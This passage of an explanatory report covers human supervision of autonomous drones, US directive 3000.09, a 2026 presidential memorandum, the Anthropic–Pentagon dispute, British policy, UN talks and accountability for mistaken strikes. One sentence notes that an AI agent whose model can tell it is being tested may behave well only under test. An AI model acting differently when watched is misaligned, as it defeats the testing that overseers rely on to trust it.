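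A supervisor can reduce the number of requests by approving several attacks together. If 100 machines work in groups of ten and each group sends one request every ten minutes, one person who spends 20 seconds on each request can answer them all in 200 seconds. However, the supervisor no longer checks each target separately. If each target has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a group of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake. If she examined all ten carefully, she would save hardly any time. Grouping works best when the targets are alike and close together, such as a column of tanks on an empty road.

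The supervisor can also approve an area and a period instead of particular targets, and let the machines attack anything within them that matches the target description. Tight limits make this much safer. If a civilian vehicle uses a road every ten minutes on average, there is a 95% chance that at least one will pass during a half-hour attack, but only a 39% chance during a five-minute attack. However, the army loses any target that arrives late or leaves the area, and the enemy may learn the limits and stay just outside them. The supervisor also does not examine individual strikes, so she needs good information about the area beforehand.

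### Stopping when the link fails

A machine can be programmed to abort by default, abandoning its attack if it loses contact. If the lieutenant's drone needs a fresh signal to continue and she can stop sending it, she no longer has to wonder whether her order to break off got through.

If drones must break off an attack whenever they lose their signal, an enemy with a jammer can stop every attack, which is the problem autonomy was meant to solve. CETC, by contrast, advertises drones that carry on without a signal. A compromise is to let a drone finish an attack after losing its link only if a person has already approved the target. That person still can't call off the attack if a bus arrives after the link is gone.

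Stopping can be dangerous too, as it was for the Navy's drone boats, so the right response to a lost link depends on where the machine is and what it carries.

### More people, or software that helps them

The simplest remedy is to hire more supervisors. Six people could handle the 100 machines in the approval example, and about 20 working in shifts could do so around the clock. The army would save less labour than it hoped, and it would have to prevent supervisors from giving conflicting orders. But 20 people for 100 machines is still far fewer per machine than Ukraine's drone attacks need. An army that can't spare that many supervisors has probably bought more machines than it can control.

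Software can instead direct a supervisor's attention. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained a program on people's choices about which of a few robots to help, then had it choose for them in a larger fleet. The program helped twelve participants in a simulated navigation task. *SAHRTA* (2020) describes a system that estimates a person's workload and adjusts the help it gives. The system lowered estimated workload when people were overloaded. In both cases the supervisor gives up some control over what she looks at. A program that ranks tasks wrongly could keep her from attending to urgent ones in time, and Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, warn that such a delay could cause a catastrophe.

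In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and give people the uncertain ones. This is sensible when a mistake means a wrong label on a news story. In an attack, it would remove human approval from the high-confidence cases, which may include some of the software's worst errors. For example, if a classifier scored a tractor as 95% likely to be a tank, no person would review that target.

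The Pentagon wants AI to do more of this work. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In June the department announced a network of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, to give commanders better information more quickly.

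An agent that summarises 100 video feeds could save a supervisor a lot of time, but she would be judging the summary and might never see a detail it left out, such as a child beside a truck. An agent that relays her orders to the drones could also misinterpret them. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that an agent is reliable if its underlying model can detect that it is being tested.

Letting the same software find a target and describe it to the supervisor is particularly risky, because one mistake can affect both the proposal and the evidence for it. The army could have a second program, trained on different images, check the first. That would catch some errors, but the two programs would also disagree about some real tanks, and a person would have to look at those.

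## Rules on human control of autonomous weapons

An army with too few supervisors could deploy its robots without any. No treaty specifically forbids this, and neither does American policy, despite frequent news reports that it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, states that the United States neither bans lethal autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control them manually.

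### What the American directive requires

The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately did not fix a level. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the kind of fighting.

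Judgment can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Suppose the lieutenant sends a drone with no radio link to search two kilometres of road for armoured vehicles for the next 20 minutes. She exercises judgment when she chooses the road, the period and the type of target. That might be enough even though she won't see what the drone hits, but it probably isn't if buses use the road. The directive leaves such questions to the officials who review the weapon and the officers who use it.

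Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who favours large numbers of cheap weapons, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version. He told reporters that this version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The rules require senior review of autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. The reviewers check that the weapon will stay within the area and time the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will end the engagement or request instructions from an operator. A drone that has lost its communications link can't request instructions, so it must end the engagement if it can't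 stay within those limits.

Many weapons don't need this review. The cases below apply the directive's exemptions to some typical machines.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone with last-mile autonomy and no other mode | No | An operator selects the target |
| Gun on a crewed ship that shoots down missiles by itself while an operator watches | No | It is supervised and defends the ship against objects |
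| The same gun, if it also selected people as targets | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment |
| Drone that selects tanks to attack while a pilot watches | Yes | It attacks instead of defending |
| Drone intended to work both with and without human selection of targets | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |

The last case depends on what the designers intend. Anduril's Altius can reportedly complete a mission by itself, but its operators approve each target. If the Pentagon intends to use the autonomous mode, the drone needs a review. Otherwise, it may be exempt.

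The directive sets stricter rules for testing than for supervision. Even weapons that are exempt from senior review need realistic tests against an enemy that adapts, and engineers must test new software to make sure it hasn't damaged critical safety features. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by its earlier approval.

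That rule was not written with Ukraine's production cycle in mind. A manufacturer that redesigns its drone every two weeks produces 26 versions a year, and someone has to decide whether each one is substantially different. Under the directive, each version is compared with the one officials approved, not with the previous one, so small changes should eventually accumulate enough to require a new review. But a programme office in a hurry could easily lose track of them.

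The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch, which helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, calls this a significant loophole. The waiver doesn't cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review. But it removes the senior officials' check that the testing was good enough, and the Pentagon's independent testing office now has half its former staff. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it grants a waiver.

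There is little public evidence that anyone has used the review, so it is hard to say how well it works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Just Security reads American policy as not currently authorising any offensive fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. Congress now requires an annual report on approvals and deployments through 2029.

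Human Rights Watch also objects that the 2023 version of the directive deletes several references to "control". An unnamed official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. That is a fair point about drafting, but the directive relies on "judgment" without defining it either.

The group's objection to the new definition of an "unintended engagement" is weaker. The group worries that the definition covers only force against the wrong target and ignores other unintended harm, such as damage to a water plant beside the right target. But the definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, which would cover at least the worst of these cases. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* describes preventing unintended engagements as the purpose of the whole policy.

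### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published one, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished an update without announcing it. The law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, but not the public.

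The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for annual reviews of the directive afterwards. The memorandum tells the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, while making sure the systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It doesn't call for a human in the loop, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". An operator who watches and sometimes intervenes could meet that definition.

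Its definition of reliability is performance without failure "under given conditions", and a drone can meet that standard on a quiet test range. Robustness is closer to what soldiers need, because it includes performance outside the conditions the designers intended. If the Pentagon applied both definitions, it would have to test its drones well beyond the conditions their makers prefer. The memorandum gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which could matter more in practice than a new definition of autonomy.

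Outside experts disagree about what to change. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon keep its definitions but explain how tightly an operator must specify a group of targets. CSIS recommends a broader change: treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and times the strike as a weapon in its own right. CSIS has the better argument when a central program assigns targets to simple drones. Each drone would look semi-autonomous if reviewers examined it separately, even though no person had selected the targets.

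NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the existing directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires rigorous tests but leaves the methods to other offices. Congress could also write its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved some rules. The annual defence bill was still under negotiation in November.

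Hegseth has sped up reviews of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. Under his instructions of 28 September, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay.

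That is sensible for a base under drone attack, where people can die during a six-month wait for approval. Many of these weapons will also be exempt from senior review if they only defend against objects and an operator supervises them. For those that are exempt, the 10-day legal review and the tests may be the main checks left.

### "AI initiates actions with human monitoring"

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the changes, which the public learned of in June from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It also describes possible future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war and enemy advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

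A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This response is compatible with the doctrine, which described a possible future, because the official was describing the present and made no promise about what would come later.

Even as a description of the present, the statement is accurate only if read generously. In automatic mode, a Phalanx gun can pick out an incoming missile and fire without human approval. The statement still holds if the Pentagon doesn't count the gun's software as AI, or if the critical decision is the crew's choice to switch on that mode. But most people would understand "in the loop" to mean that a person approves every shot, which is not the case under either reading.

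The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. It makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever tools they use. Some targeting experts hope that more AI will prevent mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. This check could catch a school that is on the map but missing from the army's target file. It doesn't need the authority to start an attack, so the army could use it and still require human approval.

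### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, supplied them to the Pentagon's classified networks but refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

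The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier could not set limits on lawful military operations. After the dispute became public in February 2026, the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that can shut a company out of defence work.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. Neither ruling was a final decision on who was right.

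June's presidential memorandum took the Pentagon's side on future contracts. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system troops depend on, or materially change it without government approval. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, this means a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law allows, but can grant exceptions for up to a year.

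There is a good military reason for this clause. If a thousand drones depended on one company's model and the company could switch it off, that switch would be a single point of failure for all of them, and an enemy who broke into the company's computers might be able to use it. But there is a case for letting a company refuse a use before it signs, because a maker usually knows more than its customers about when its product fails. A refusal at that stage would not strand troops who depend on the model, and the government could still look for another supplier.

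Anthropic's rival OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon soon after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI published a clause barring its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, not human control, so it is unclear how many weapons the clause covers.

Anthropic's own limit would also be hard to apply, because a language model is more likely to rank targets or plan missions than to steer a drone into a truck. If a model ranked 100 targets and an officer approved them all in five minutes, a person would have made every final decision but spent an average of only three seconds on each.

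### Britain's undefined promise

The British government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence added that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate" in the American policy, although the British position sounds firmer.

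The ministry has also declined to define an autonomous weapon. A 2017 definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent", which no drone in Ukraine does. Under that definition, even a Russian V2U drone searching a road for targets would count as automated rather than autonomous, and Britain could have built thousands of similar drones without breaking its promise.

In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep people in control throughout a weapon's life and take a lead in the international talks. The government replied in 2024 that it would not adopt an official definition, because a narrow one could quickly go out of date and complicate diplomacy.

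The American definition has hardly changed since 2012, even though technology moves fast, because it depends on who selects the target and not on how the software works. The ministry could adopt it now. Without a definition, Parliament can't check whether the government is keeping its promise. This is becoming more pressing because Britain announced a plan in 2025 to spend more than £1 billion on technology that includes a "digital targeting web" connecting its sensors and weapons.

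### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the convention's members asked the experts to work out the elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding.

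The experts agreed their text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Drafts from 2025 described the weapons much as the Pentagon does, as ones that can select and engage a target without human intervention. They called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the Americans' preferred term, "judgement", with the campaigners', "control". Agreement on elements was a real advance after so many years, but under the mandate it committed no government to a treaty.

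The convention's review conference, held from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with that work. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but the conference didn't agree to do so.

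*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Geo News, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement left open whether any future rules would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Both reactions are reasonable, since the text keeps a treaty possible but allows two more years of talks while Russia is already testing these weapons on a city.

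The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so one member can block a treaty even if 100 others support it. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 by 166 votes to 3.

A treaty made that way would probably lack the main producers. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines still changed the behaviour of some countries outside it, including the United States, which greatly reduced its use of them. But this restraint weakened once a large war began. The United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

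### Would a treaty help?

The Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians, and would require a person to be able to step in. Human Rights Watch makes similar proposals and bases its general rule on "meaningful human control".

The best argument for such limits is that a commander who approves only a target description can't judge the circumstances of each strike, and existing law doesn't specify how much she must know in advance. One army could allow a weapon to operate for five minutes over an empty road, another could allow six hours over a town, and both could claim to comply with the same law.

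Limits on targets and places also reduce mistakes, because the program has fewer objects to mistake for a target. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. This delay matters because armies will be much less willing to give up these drones once they own hundreds of thousands of them and have built their training around them.

Opponents reply that the law already bans indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon an army uses. The American government adds that automated targeting can let weapons "strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Israel has made a similar humanitarian argument, and Russia says existing law is enough. All three countries' militaries want these weapons, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, though the arguments could still be right.

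Opponents' strongest argument against a treaty banning drones that choose their own targets concerns a defending army whose radio links the enemy has jammed. The army can't steer its drones, so without ones that choose their own targets, it may shell the area instead, hitting whoever is there. A drone that looked for tanks and came down in a field if it found none could well kill fewer civilians. The attacker might also ignore the treaty.

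This shows that a total ban could do harm in some battles, but few of the treaty's supporters want one. Under the Red Cross proposal, an army could still send a drone to attack tanks in open country, as long as the mission was short and someone could call it off. The main disagreement is over jammed drones, which nobody can call off, and weapons that target people.

No army has published a comparison of how often its autonomous drones and its artillery hit civilians in similar places, though such evidence could narrow this disagreement. The American claim is therefore plausible but unproven, and so is the opposite claim that such drones would kill more civilians than the weapons they replace.

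The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, which states can agree on more quickly than a treaty but can also abandon more easily. The code of conduct it proposed in 2021 won little support, but 58 states had endorsed its 2023 political declaration on military AI by November 2024.

### How would anyone check?

Inspectors would have trouble counting autonomous drones, because an autonomous drone may differ from a semi-autonomous one only in a software setting. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles in 1987, inspectors could count the missiles and watch crews destroy them.

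Random inspections would work well against a country that kept forbidden software on its drones in peacetime. If 1% of 100,000 drones had it and inspectors could recognise it, checking 300 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a government could keep every drone legal until a war began and then install the forbidden software within a day through an update. Most governments would also refuse to show foreign inspectors their targeting code, since anyone who knows how the software recognises a tank can learn how to hide one.

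Physical clues don't settle whether a drone selected its own target, since even one without a radio may be flying to coordinates that a person chose. If a program on a distant server selects the targets, which CSIS expects to become more common, taking the drone apart may reveal nothing about that program.

Wreckage is more useful. For example, Ukrainian officials found code listing types of target on the computer from one of the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could add to such evidence by requiring armies to record who approved each target, when and on what information, and to store the record off the drone. Investigators could then ask for this record after a suspicious attack. A government could forge it, but would have to make it match the wreckage, the video and its own soldiers' accounts.

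The difficulty of verifying compliance is a serious argument against relying on a treaty to stop a surprise deployment, but a weaker argument against having one. Nobody inspects armies in advance to make sure they won't shoot prisoners, yet the ban on shooting prisoners is still worth having because soldiers know from it what to refuse and courts know what to punish. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which has no inspection system, shows the danger of relying on a treaty alone. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

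### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the lieutenant follows the rules and sends an approved drone to the road, within its permitted area and time, and it hits a bus and kills the passengers. It is hard to point to anyone who did something criminal, because the testers measured the error rate honestly, the senior officials read the results, and the manufacturer met its contract.

Both the directive and the June memorandum keep humans responsible. The directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war. But this responsibility doesn't make someone guilty of a war crime, which generally requires intent or something close to it, such as knowingly taking an unjustified risk. An officer who relied on an official approval can usually deny both.

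If a drone attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 flights, an officer who orders 300 flights has a 26% chance of at least one wrong attack. She knows that somebody may die by mistake, though not who or when. Officers who order artillery fire accept similar risks, and the law allows this if the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. She would have a much weaker defence if she had sent the drone somewhere it had never been tested.

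The case of the scattered tanks is harder. According to Just Security, if a commander approves an attack on one formation and the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether he would be responsible for an unlawful strike. Clear instructions would help. If the commander requires the drones to break off once the formation disperses, and the software fails to follow that instruction, the fault lies with the machine or its makers. A commander who gives no instruction on this should have to explain why.

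The manufacturer may be difficult to sue. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over defective designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor had warned the government of dangers it knew about. The warning requirement encourages companies to disclose faults, but government approval can protect the company as well as the officer.

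Human crews don't guarantee accountability either. In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The United States court-martialed no one, and eight years later it paid the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. When an American F-16 pilot killed four Canadian soldiers in 2002, the Air Force could at least question him, and it reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

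A government could agree in advance to compensate the victims of any mistaken attack by its autonomous weapons, without waiting for a criminal conviction and whether or not anyone was at fault. This would give the government a financial reason to reduce errors, but it wouldn't explain why a drone selected the wrong target. To find that out, investigators would need the software version, the target description and the name of the person who approved the flight. The army would have to save these records before launch, because the drone's own copy is destroyed on impact.
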